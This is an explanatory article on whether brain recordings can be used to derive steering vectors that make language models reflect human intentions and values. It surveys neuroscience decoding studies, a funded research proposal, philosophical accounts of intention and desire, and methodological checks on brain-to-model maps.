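# Whether brain signals for concepts carry intentions and values

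## What it means to anchor a model's steering to brain recordings

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. For each input it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can change what the model writes by adding another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations while it runs. Most steering vectors come from text. A researcher runs contrasting sentences through the model and uses the difference between the resulting activations as the vector. A few researchers have proposed deriving the vector from recordings of human brains instead. They hope that brain activity contains information missing from text, especially about what people intend and value, and that steering a model with such a vector would make it reflect those intentions and values more faithfully.

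Anchoring a model's steering to brain recordings combines two lines of work. Since at least 2008, neuroscientists have fitted statistical maps between the meanings of words and the brain activity of people who read or hear them. Steering is a much newer machine learning technique. What combining them can achieve depends first on what the recordings measure.

### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind most of this work, measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that lag behind it by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and returns one number per voxel per scan. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the time for a whole-brain scan as one to four seconds. People speak roughly two or three words a second, so a single scan usually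 mixes the responses to several words.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields from electrical activity in the cortex, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly, because signals from many places blend before they reach the sensors.

Implanted electrodes avoid most of this trade-off, but they require surgery and cover very little of the brain. Some lie on the brain's surface, and others penetrate it and can isolate single neurons. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 133 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of ten people who were awake during brain surgery and listening to sentences. Nineteen of the neurons (14%) fired selectively for words from particular categories, such as food or animals.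 A classifier using the activity of these neurons picked the right category out of nine for 31% of new words, compared with 11% by chance. When seven of the participants heard the same words in scrambled order, the neurons' selectivity dropped from 0.34 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sentence around a word evidently affects the response, though this comparison used only nine neurons.

### Neural correlates of concepts

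Results of this kind establish a neural correlate of a concept: brain activity that varies reliably with which concept a person is reading, hearing, seeing or thinking about. The classic demonstration with fMRI is by Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*. Nine people viewed 60 concrete nouns with pictures, six times each. The researchers described every noun by 25 numbers, which recorded how often it appears near each of 25 verbs ("eat", "push", "ride" and so on) in a trillion-word collection of text. They then predicted the activity of each voxel as a weighted sum:

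$$y_v = \sum_{i=1}^{25} c_{vi}\, f_i(w)$$

Here $f_i(w)$ is the number that links the noun $w$ to verb $i$. Regression on the scans estimates the weight $c_{vi}$, which is how strongly that verb's feature drives voxel $v$. "Celery" scores 0.84 on "eat", so its predicted image contains a large share of the "eat" pattern.

To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues fitted it on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the other two, and checked whether the predictions matched the right scans. They did 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and between 68% and 85% of the time for individual participants. Accuracy fell to 62% when the two nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn.

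Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, used hours of spoken stories instead of isolated nouns. According to *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), the team represented each word by 985 numbers derived from co-occurrence in text and fitted a separate regression for every voxel in seven listeners. The result was a coarse atlas of which kinds of meaning drive which patches of cortex. A commentary in Discover argued that the method might distinguish a thought about "child" from one about "yellow", but would struggle with "blue" against "yellow" or "son" against "daughter". Mitchell and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when the concepts came from the same category.

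### Encoding, decoding and steering

Both fMRI studies used encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain activity from features of the stimulus. The features can be verb counts, but *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* used 300 features per word from a small neural network. It fitted them to 59,421 voxels in 19 story listeners, producing a map of 59,421 by 300 weights. To use a language model's activations as the features instead, a researcher feeds the story to the model, stores its activations at each word, and regresses the scans on them.

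Decoding means inferring a stimulus, a mental state or a choice from brain activity. If $X$ stands for the features of the stimulus and $Y$ for the recordings, an encoding model is a function $f_e: X \to Y$ and a decoder of stimuli is a function $f_d: Y \to X$. Oota and colleagues note that researchers commonly fit both by ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. When the features are a model's activations, a fitted function in either direction can be called a "brain-to-model map". The usual measure of its quality is the brain score, which is how well the activations predict brain activity not used in the fitting. Karamolegkou and colleagues consider the evidence from such measures ambiguous so far.

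Tang and colleagues published the best-known decoder of continuous language in May 2023. It produces text that approximates a story a person has heard or imagined in the scanner. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, the decoder needs extensive training for each user and doesn't give an exact transcript. A language model supplies informed guesses about the words, so some of the text's fluency comes from the model's statistics of English rather than from the brain.

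Steering needs no brain at all. *Activation Addition* describes the basic recipe. Take two contrasting prompts, say "love" and "hate", run each through the model, and subtract one set of activations from the other. During later runs, add a multiple of the difference:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{hate}})$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports steering and monitoring for more than 500 concepts with directions that its method extracts from the activations. Braun (2026) found that steering vectors work on average but are unreliable for many target behaviours.

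To derive a steering vector from brain recordings, a researcher looks for a pattern of brain activity that differs between two mental states, then uses a brain-to-model map to turn the pattern into a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can already get usable directions for hundreds of concepts from text with almost no effort, so the extra step of using brain recordings is worthwhile only if the brain pattern adds something that the text does not.

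### The Thiergart and Dalrymple proposal

Lisa Thiergart and David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed an experiment like this on Manifund, a website where donors fund posted projects. Thiergart had co-authored the original activation-addition work, and Dalrymple had studied systems neuroscience at Harvard. They built on findings that adding vectors to a language model's activations can make its text resemble that of people in different mental states, and that a simple linear map can link the internal representations of two models. They hypothesized that simple maps can also link some aspects of human brain states to the internal representations of language models.

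If so, Thiergart and Dalrymple argued, developers could steer a model towards a specific person's brain states so that it better represents that person's attitudes and opinions. Developers could also train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to reproduce humanlike brain states while they evaluate. Thiergart and Dalrymple expected such reward models to perform better on unfamiliar inputs. They also hoped to improve scientific understanding of where human and model behaviour are similar. Their larger aim was to model the process by which people make value judgements, rather than only the statistics of their behaviour.

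The plan was modest, with a budget of about $244,000 including a buffer. This covered 25 volunteers for one hour each, 25 hours of fMRI at $660 an hour, six months of a researcher's time and three months of a machine-learning engineer's. The researchers thought they needed at least 20 to 25 hours of scanning. Participants would have had a screen and a scanner-safe keyboard. The task itself was to be designed in the first stage. That choice matters because a person who only reads in the scanner has few intentions to record. The proposal also lists the risk that AI systems may not make value judgements as humans do, in which case the work would be wasted.

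The experiment had not begun by the last update on Manifund. One of its funders, Marcus Abramovitch, asked Thiergart about progress and reported that the project had not reached its minimum funding. Thiergart and Dalrymple were to decide whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the money. There appears to be no later report that the experiment started. Other groups have since tried related approaches. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) derives steering axes from MEG recordings of people listening to stories, and *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* uses fMRI signals to improve deductive reasoning in ten models. Neither tests whether a person's attitudes carry over.

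### What the NeuroAI roadmap hopes to infer

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), makes the fullest case for using neural data in this way. One of its proposals is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, which means training a model further so that its internal states come to resemble recorded ones. The appeal is access to mental states that behaviour can hide, and the paper lists motivation, intent, malice, duplicity, sycophancy and judgements about trust and morality. For example, a person may use the same sentence to praise a plan sincerely or to please the boss, and the sentence alone gives a model no information about which.

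Mineault and colleagues argue that neural data would be worth its cost if behaviour cannot reveal the information at all, or if a recording delivers more bits per dollar. The second condition is hard to meet. They cite estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech and about 10 for a wide range of overt behaviour, compared with reported rates of 6.56 for handwriting from electrodes in the cortex, 6.95 for text from fMRI and 1.31 for free spelling with EEG. These figures measure how fast letters, words and images can be decoded from brain recordings, so they provide little information about intentions. The only entry in their comparison with "intention" in its label is for intended movements, decoded at 0.087 bits per second from ultrasound imaging of a very small volume of brain.

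Mineault and colleagues also recommend at least ten hours of recording per person to overcome noise, ten times what Thiergart and Dalrymple budgeted. They know of no clear demonstration that bears directly on safety, though fine-tuning speech models on fMRI from story listening has improved performance on tasks that depend on meaning. The one attempt they cite that used fMRI from moral decisions gave a null result, perhaps because there was too little data. In *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, which discusses work of this type, the researchers concede that their first attempt made no concrete connection to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

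In a separate proposal in the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues would like to infer the brain's reward functions, the rules by which it scores outcomes as good or bad, from behaviour, anatomy and neural recordings. Developers could then build the desirable ones into AI systems and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. This is difficult because many different objectives can fit the same data. In one comparison they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so a good fit did not reveal the brain's objective. Human rewards also change with hunger, thirst, age and company, so there may be no single reward function to find.

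### The objection

Critics of brain-anchored steering distinguish the content of a mental state from the person's attitude toward it. Two people can read "the door is open" and take in the same content, while one hopes to leave and the other fears an intruder. Intentions and values are attitudes, and the critics object that brain-to-model maps capture only content.

The strong form of the objection is that the signals behind these maps carry only perceptual and linguistic content, so a steering vector built on them would be a noisy and expensive copy of one built from text. The way researchers have gathered the data makes this somewhat plausible. The 25 verbs that Mitchell and colleagues used do not include "want" or "intend". The only attitude on the list is "fear", and it measures how often a noun appears with that verb in text, not what the participant felt. Oota and colleagues describe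 the models in their survey as covering a small subset of cognition, chiefly vision, hearing and language. Maps made without reading fit the pattern too. Freie Universität Berlin describes a study in which fMRI patterns from eight people looking at photographs corresponded closely to a language model's representations of written descriptions of the same scenes, so the shared content was the scene. The strong form is sensible only as a claim about the recordings that people have linked to language models, not about the whole brain, because Mineault and colleagues point to imaging studies that find reward signals in deep structures such as the ventral striatum.

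The weak form is that those recordings contain mostly content, with some trace of what a person wants or means to do, and that the maps lose that trace. An encoding model that takes only stimulus features as input must give the same prediction whenever the stimulus is the same. If a listener hears one story twice, first for pleasure and then to find an error in it, $X$ does not change, so $f_e(X)$ does not change either, and any effect of the new aim on brain activity ends up in the error term. Similarly, training a decoder to recover the stimulus pushes it to treat that activity as noise.

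If the strong form is true, anyone building such a vector needs different recordings, because a better map won't help. If the weak form is true, the existing kinds of recording might be enough, provided that the builder fits the map to differences in aim or valuation instead of differences in wording. The studies by Mitchell and colleagues and by Huth and colleagues cannot show which form is true, because they varied the words but never the listener's or reader's purpose.

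## Decide what would count as an intention or a value

Researchers looking for intentions or values in brain recordings need to decide beforehand what would count as one, because a decoder can usually detect some difference between two conditions, and researchers can be tempted to name that difference after whatever they hoped to find.

### Four things one word can hide

Suppose that Maria's business partner has cheated her, and a scientist claims to have found "revenge" in her brain activity. The claim could mean four different things. The activity could reflect her concept of revenge, which is her knowledge that it means harming someone in return for a harm. People with no grudges have this concept too. The activity could also reflect her attributing a wish for revenge to someone else, such as the hero of a novel she is reading. It could reflect her own desire to hurt her partner, and perhaps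 an intention to do so. Or it could reflect whether she endorses that desire. She might wish she could let the matter go, or she might conclude after long thought that he deserves whatever she can do to him.

Attributing a state to someone is easy to mistake for being in that state, because both involve an attitude. Suppose a decoder can tell from brain activity whether someone is reading "he wants revenge" or "he fears revenge". It can distinguish wanting from fearing, but the character is the one who wants revenge. Even "I want revenge", read from a screen, is only a sentence about wanting. Because an attitude can be part of the content a person takes in, recordings of people listening to stories can contain plenty of information about the characters' wants and plans and still contain nothing about what the listeners themselves want.

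### Content, attitude and direction of fit

EPFL, a Swiss technical university, illustrates the difference between content and attitude with a plan to visit the zoo tomorrow. The plan is the content of the intention, and the commitment to carrying it out is the attitude. Someone who only admires the plan has the same content in mind without the commitment.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a well-known example of how intending differs from believing. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list and the basket don't match, as Thompson explains in *Intention* (1998), the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. In John Searle's terms, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit,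 and desires and intentions have a world-to-mind one.

An experimenter can use this by creating a mismatch. If a participant is trying to keep a lamp green and it turns red, activity that encodes the lamp's colour should change with the lamp, while activity that encodes the goal should continue to represent green until the participant corrects the colour. But wishes have the same direction of fit as intentions, and someone can want the lamp to be green without planning to change it.

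### Intention as commitment to a plan

In Bratman's (1987) influential account, intentions are elements of partial plans, which people fill in as circumstances become clearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. An intention controls what the person does, resists reconsideration, and gives them a starting point for working out the means. For example, Maria may want revenge more than anything and still be undecided. Once she intends to report her partner to the tax office, she stops debating whether to do it, starts working out which documents she needs, and turns down any settlement that would require her silence.

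Intentions can also differ from judgements of value. A smoker can conclude that she ought to quit and still decide to carry on smoking. Bratman pointed out that people can also choose between options they consider equally good, such as two identical bales of hay. An experiment could therefore offer participants two options they value equally. A signal that carried only value could not predict which one they would take, so any brain activity that did predict it must carry something else. That could be an intention, but it could also be a random bias that tips the choice.

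On Bratman's account, researchers should look for activity that lasts from the decision to the action, survives distractions, and affects which means the person chooses. The account does not name a brain region, but Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, attribute this kind of extended, deliberate control to the front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, although they doubt that it contains intentions as such. They also describe a common view of intentions as a hierarchy, with long-term plans at the top and specific movements at the bottom. A recording from just before a button press may capture mostly the bottom level, such as which finger is about to move. That is of little use for making a language model reflect a person's aims.

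Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* lists several philosophers who reduce intention to certain desires and beliefs. If they are right, there is no separate intention signal to find, and researchers would have to measure both what a person wants and what the person believes will bring it about.

### Desire as reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder connected desire to neuroscience more directly in his book *Three Faces of Desire*. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder treats reward as fundamental. In his view, desires are states of the brain's reward system, and motivation and pleasure are their usual effects. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he rejects two widely accepted theories, the standard theory, which ties desire to motivation, and the hedonic theory, which ties it to pleasure.

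Atheist Ethicist (2018), a philosophy blog, summarizes part of Schroeder's argument, which is that intentional action has two main inputs in the brain. One comes from the perceptual and association areas of the cortex, which we may associate with beliefs and judgements. Schroeder identifies the other as the reward and punishment system. He uses this against theories that equate wanting something with judging it to be good. If those theories were correct, researchers could look for desires wherever the brain makes such judgements.

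If Schroeder is right, a study that records only the cortex while people read or listen misses the reward system activity that makes a state a desire. But a measure of overall reward activity gives at best the strength of a desire, not its object, so it could not distinguish Maria's wish for revenge from an equally strong wish for lunch. Anyone building a steering vector from desires would therefore need activity from the reward system to identify the attitude, activity from the cortex to identify the content, and evidence that both belong to the same desire.

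### Endorsement as a second-order desire

A person can have a desire without endorsing it. The usual terms for describing this come from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person." In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that succeeds in producing action.

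Frankfurt describes two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and also want not to take it (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2019). The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take it to win. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which desire wins. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that the unwilling addict can meaningfully describe the force that moves him to take the drug as not his own.

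Both addicts may feel the same craving and take the same drug, so their reward activity and behaviour need not differ. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe the desire for an addictive drug as taking on a life of its own once addiction begins. A steering vector built from the strongest value signal in the unwilling addict's brain could encode the desire he wishes he didn't have.

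Frankfurt's account does not identify a brain region either, but it implies that researchers should compare cases in which a person wants something and endorses that desire with cases in which the person wants it just as much but disowns the desire. Activity that appears whenever people think about their own desires is not enough to show endorsement, because people can think about a desire without endorsing it. Endorsement also does not guarantee good values, since Maria may wholeheartedly endorse her revenge.

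### Whether a pattern of activity can be an intention

Bratman identifies an intention largely by what it does, which makes it hard to find one in a snapshot of brain activity. Functionalists hold more generally that a state counts as an intention because of the role it plays, such as committing the person to a course of action, regardless of what the state is made of. The same pattern of activity could play a different role in another brain, and then it would not be an intention.

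*No Intentions in the Brain* (2019) defends a more radical view, based on Wittgenstein's philosophy, that intentions are not mental states at all. Suppose Charles intends to go to a party next week. On this view, a pattern over time makes this true: he prepares for the party, avoids conflicting appointments, looks forward to it, and has an answer when someone asks whether he has bought a gift. No single element is essential, and nobody can have an intention for just a second. The view would explain why neuroscientists have not found intentions.

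Neuroscience gives this some support. Uithol and colleagues note that studies have located intentions in very different regions, and that predictive activity begins anywhere from 300 milliseconds to ten seconds before people report deciding. They argue that prefrontal activity changes too much with context to be the stable state that the word "intention" suggests. Schurger and Uithol (2015), in *Nowhere and Everywhere*, similarly trace actions to many interacting causes in the brain rather than one central origin.

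However, a pattern can indicate an intention without being one, just as a high thermometer reading can indicate an infection. *No Intentions in the Brain* accepts that there are often real facts about what someone intends, and brain activity can correlate with those facts. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, argue that researchers could use neural data to learn about mental content without learning much about how the brain works. They imagine people searching the same scenes for dogs in one condition and for trees in another, while a decoder tries to recover the instruction from brain activity. The decoder could succeed without revealing how the brain stores a goal.

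This reply seems good enough for steering, but the indicator then has to be reliable. Neuroscientists call the step from brain activity to a mental state "reverse inference". Poldrack, who criticized its common use in 2006, mentions a marketing writer who inferred from unpublished fMRI data that people are "in love" with their iPhones. The weakness of such inferences is easy to see from Bayes' rule:

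$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(A \mid I)\,P(I) + P(A \mid \text{not } I)\,P(\text{not } I)}$$

Here $I$ means that the person has the intention and $A$ means that the activity occurs. Suppose that the activity occurs in 80% of trials with the intention and 40% of trials without it. If half of all trials involve the intention, as in a balanced experiment, observing the activity raises the probability of the intention from 50% to 67%. If the intention is present only a tenth of the time, as may be the case outside the experiment, the probability rises from 10% to 18%, so the activity is a much weaker indicator.

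### Information present and information used

Even a reliable indicator may reflect information that the brain never uses. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticizes what it calls the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence about what the activity represents. The usual tool is a linear classifier, which can use any weighted combination of voxels that separates the conditions, even one that the rest of the brain doesn't use.

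Ritchie and colleagues' best example comes from vision. Area V5/MT+ specializes in motion, and most of its cells encode the direction of movement. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half of the cells are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI study they cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The difference appears to come from a bias in how early visual areas respond, which has little to do with how those areas encode motion. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. In macaques, researchers could not decode face identity from fMRI in some areas where recordings of single neurons show that the brain strongly represents it. So a failure to decode an intention from a region does not show that the region plays no part in intending.

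Someone who intends to act may also be more alert, tense a muscle, or silently repeat the instruction. A decoder can use any of these even if none of them guides the action. *Mental state decoders* (2024) similarly argues that fMRI decoders in general cannot separate neural mechanisms from their by-products. A steering vector derived from a by-product would encode alertness or inner speech instead of the person's aim.

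### Five tests

These distinctions lead to five tests that a builder can apply to a candidate signal.

The fixed-words test keeps the words or stimulus the same, changes the person's aim or how much they value something, and checks whether the signal changes. The search for dogs or trees in the same scenes is one example. For values, an experimenter could show people the same photograph of a meal before and after they eat. A signal that passes must reflect more than the stimulus, but it may still not reflect the aim. People looking for dogs attend to different parts of the scene than people looking for trees, and they may be repeating the word "dogs" to themselves.

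The changed-words test helps with that last possibility. The experimenter keeps the aim or valuation the same, changes the words or stimulus, and checks whether the signal stays. For example, a decoder trained on trials with written instructions should also work when pictures give the instructions. Passing shows that the signal does not depend on particular wording. Passing this test alone does not show that the signal carries an attitude, because the concept of revenge also stays the same when "vengeance" replaces "revenge". A signal needs to pass both tests before it is a serious candidate. A partial failure is harder to interpret, because activity that controls action may vary with context, as Uithol and colleagues argue.

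In the choice test, the experimenter checks whether the brain signal and the stimulus together predict what the person does better than the stimulus alone. If $s$ is the stimulus (including the instructions), $b$ the brain signal and $c$ the choice, then $P(c \mid s, b)$ must predict new choices better than $P(c \mid s)$. If it does, the recording contains information about the person that the stimulus lacks. That information may not be about an intention, because a habit, a preference or an expectation of acting can also predict a choice.

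A pass also doesn't show that the brain uses the signal. Ritchie and colleagues describe an fMRI study in which people judged shapes. Researchers could decode the shape category from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. Only the later area's decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that only its information might drive behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues consider even a link to behaviour insufficient, because activity can correlate with the information that the brain uses without being used itself.

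In the intervention test, the experimenter alters the signal, for example by stimulating the brain, and checks whether choice or action changes as predicted. Of the five tests, this one gives the best evidence, if passed, that the activity helps to produce behaviour, provided that the stimulation didn't also affect something else. But causing an action is not the same as intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, becomes nervous because of this intention, and shakes from nerves. The intention caused the shaking, but the person did not shake intentionally. Stimulation could likewise produce a movement without involving the person's plans. A more demanding version would change which button achieves the goal and check whether the stimulated person still pursues the predicted goal by pressing the new button.

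The reflection test is for endorsed values. It requires a conflict between what a person endorses and what is rewarding at that moment, as when a smoker wants a cigarette now but stands by her decision to quit, and it checks which of the two the signal matches. A signal that matches the endorsement is not simply a measure of current reward, but it could still reflect the effort of self-control or the answer the smoker thinks the experimenter wants to hear. A signal that fails this test can still be a good signal of intention, because people often intend things they don't endorse. The builder can then say that the vector derives from what the person meant to do, but not that it derives from what the person endorses.

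## Check what a brain-to-model map captures

A high brain score shows that a language model's activations vary together with a person's brain activity, but it doesn't show why. Both could depend on what the words mean, or on something simpler, such as the length of each sentence. Anyone who wants to derive a steering vector from a brain-to-model map has to find out which, because the vector can only contain what the map captures.

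Much of the evidence comes from one fMRI dataset, which Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. In the version that later studies use, nine people read 384 sentences and six read another 243, with five people reading both sets. The sentences formed short passages on topics such as beekeeping and clothes. Each sentence stayed on screen for four seconds, and participants read it three times, in separate sessions.

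### Fit the map and score it

The researcher begins by giving the model the text that the participants read and storing the activations at one layer. Most of these studies use GPT2-XL, a model from 2019 with 48 layers. Each layer produces 1,600 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Pereira's data contain only one brain response per sentence, so the researcher must reduce each sentence's activations to one list of 1,600 numbers. The researcher can keep only the last token's activations, or average or add the activations of all the tokens.

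How a model's tokens are combined can change which models appear to predict brain data better. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, compared models that read only left to right, like GPT2-XL, with models that read in both directions. The left-to-right models predicted Pereira's data significantly better in 51% of the pairwise comparisons when the researchers kept only the last token, but in less than 10% when they averaged or summed the tokens.

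Next, the researcher fits a separate ridge regression for every voxel:

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y_v - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

$y_v$ holds the responses of voxel $v$ to the training sentences, and $X$ has one row per sentence and one column per activation. The first term measures how badly the weights $w$ fit the responses, and the second penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, a regression with 1,600 weights can reproduce the responses to 300 training sentences exactly, including the noise, and then predict responses to new sentences poorly. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by trying several values on a portion of the training data.

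The fitted weights then predict the responses to sentences that the researcher held out. One common score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and actual responses. Another is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 0.10 means that the map's squared errors are 10% smaller than those from guessing the average training response every time. A map that does worse than this guess gets a negative score.

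Even a perfect model of the text could not predict random fluctuations in the scans, so researchers often divide the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that the data allow. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) estimated a ceiling of 0.32, measured as a correlation, for Pereira's data by predicting each participant's voxels from those of the other participants and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. GPT2-XL scored 0.35, or 109% of the ceiling.

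A model can exceed a ceiling of this kind because the researcher fits the regression to each person's own responses, which can include consistent reactions that nobody else shares. The ceiling leaves out such reactions, so it is a poor guide for anyone interested in intentions and values. If one reader finds beekeeping repulsive and the others don't, her reaction doesn't raise the ceiling. Averaging over the three readings also weakens any response that differed between them, such as curiosity the first time and boredom by the third. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. "Explainable" covers only what their estimate of the ceiling counted as signal, so the model could still miss a lot of personal brain activity.

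### Divide the explained variance among rival features

The score of a single model doesn't reveal which of its features did the work. To find out, researchers fit the regression again with simpler features, and once more with both sets together. Suppose that sentence length and position explain 0.10 of the variance in a voxel, that the model's activations explain 0.12, and that the two sets together explain 0.13. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

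$$\text{added by the model} = 0.13 - 0.10 = 0.03$$
$$\text{added by the simple features} = 0.13 - 0.12 = 0.01$$
$$\text{shared} = 0.10 + 0.12 - 0.13 = 0.09$$

The simple features account for 0.09 of the model's 0.12, or 75%, so the model adds 0.03. A researcher who had fitted only the model would have credited it with the full 0.12, four times what it adds.

The shared 0.09 could come from sentence length itself or from meaning that goes with length, since longer sentences usually convey more. Variance partitioning can't separate the two if they always occur together in the stimuli. Much of the remaining 0.87 is noise, but it also includes any effect of the reader's aims that the features don't capture.

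A joint regression with a single penalty for all features tends to underweight the small set, which has only a handful of features against 1,600. Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each set its own penalty. A joint regression can also predict worse than a regression on just one of the sets, because extra features make it easier to fit noise. To address this, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) let each voxel use whichever combination of features predicted it best.

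### Change the sentence and see what the score loses

Kauf and colleagues fitted the map with original sentences, such as "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". They then gave GPT2-XL altered versions of the held-out sentences and checked how well its activations still predicted the brain responses to the originals. The alterations reordered the words, removed certain kinds of words, or replaced the whole sentence.

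| What GPT2-XL received | Brain score ($r$) |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 |
| Related words moved far apart (two versions) | 0.30 and 0.28 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only ("in", "every", "to", "that") | 0.06 |
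| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| A sentence from another passage on the same topic | 0.11 |
| A random sentence | 0.01 |
| A random list of words | 0.03 |

Reversing the whole sentence lowered the model's score by about a quarter, while deleting the content words lowered it by 83%. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the map depends mainly on the meanings of individual words (lexical-semantic content) and much less on grammar. The pattern was largely the same when they also fitted the map with altered sentences, so unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain it.

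The score for swapping in another sentence from the same passage is less informative than it looks, because on average 54% of the sentences in this condition were the originals. Kauf and colleagues could only exchange sentences within the held-out set, which often contained just one sentence from a passage, so that sentence stayed in place. The main pattern held when they repeated the analysis with a larger held-out set, which reduced the figure to 17%.

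All of these manipulations changed the text given to the model while leaving the experiment unchanged for the people in the scanner, so the result shows which parts of the text the map relies on.

### Keep neighbouring sentences out of the test

Like Schrimpf and colleagues, Kauf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. With these "shuffled splits", the second sentence of a passage can be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set. Brain responses that are close in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A map can use this resemblance by matching a test sentence to its passage and predicting something close to the neighbouring responses.

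Hadidi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that contains no language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira's data, over 50% in electrode recordings of people reading single sentences, and nearly 100% in fMRI of people listening to stories.

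Researchers can fix this by holding out entire passages, a method called contiguous splits. The language-free model then scored zero, because knowing which passage a sentence belongs to doesn't help if the training set contains nothing from that passage. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

Contiguous splits also reversed some of the results. In Pereira's data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how Hadidi and colleagues combined the tokens. A builder who picks the layer with the best brain score could therefore steer the wrong part of the model because of how someone split the data.

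Contiguous splits also undermined the best-known claim by Schrimpf and colleagues, that models better at predicting the next word are better at predicting brain activity. The relationship held only if the comparison included static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Among models that use context, it was no longer significant in any of the three datasets.

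Shuffled splits may explain part of the pattern that Kauf and colleagues found. Content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" reveal which passage a sentence came from, but function words give almost no clue. A map that captured only a sentence's passage would therefore score well on scrambled sentences and paraphrases, and poorly on function words or sentences from a different passage on the same topic, which is close to the pattern in Kauf's results. The results are still good evidence that content words drive the score, but the score may partly reflect when people read a sentence, not only how they understood it.

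### Compare the model with length, position and single words

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove every simple explanation. Feghhi and colleagues described each sentence in Pereira's data with five numbers that encode its word count and its position in the passage. They then added, in order, static embeddings of the content words, embeddings that distinguish a word's senses (a computer mouse and the animal), and a representation of the sentence's grammatical structure. At each stage, they calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL the features included so far could also explain.

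| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The static embeddings in this table included some information from context, because Feghhi and colleagues had replaced the pronouns with the nouns they stood for. But when they left the pronouns in and used GloVe, a standard set of static embeddings, the shares were 85% and 90%. So word embeddings with no context can achieve most of GPT2-XL's performance on this dataset.

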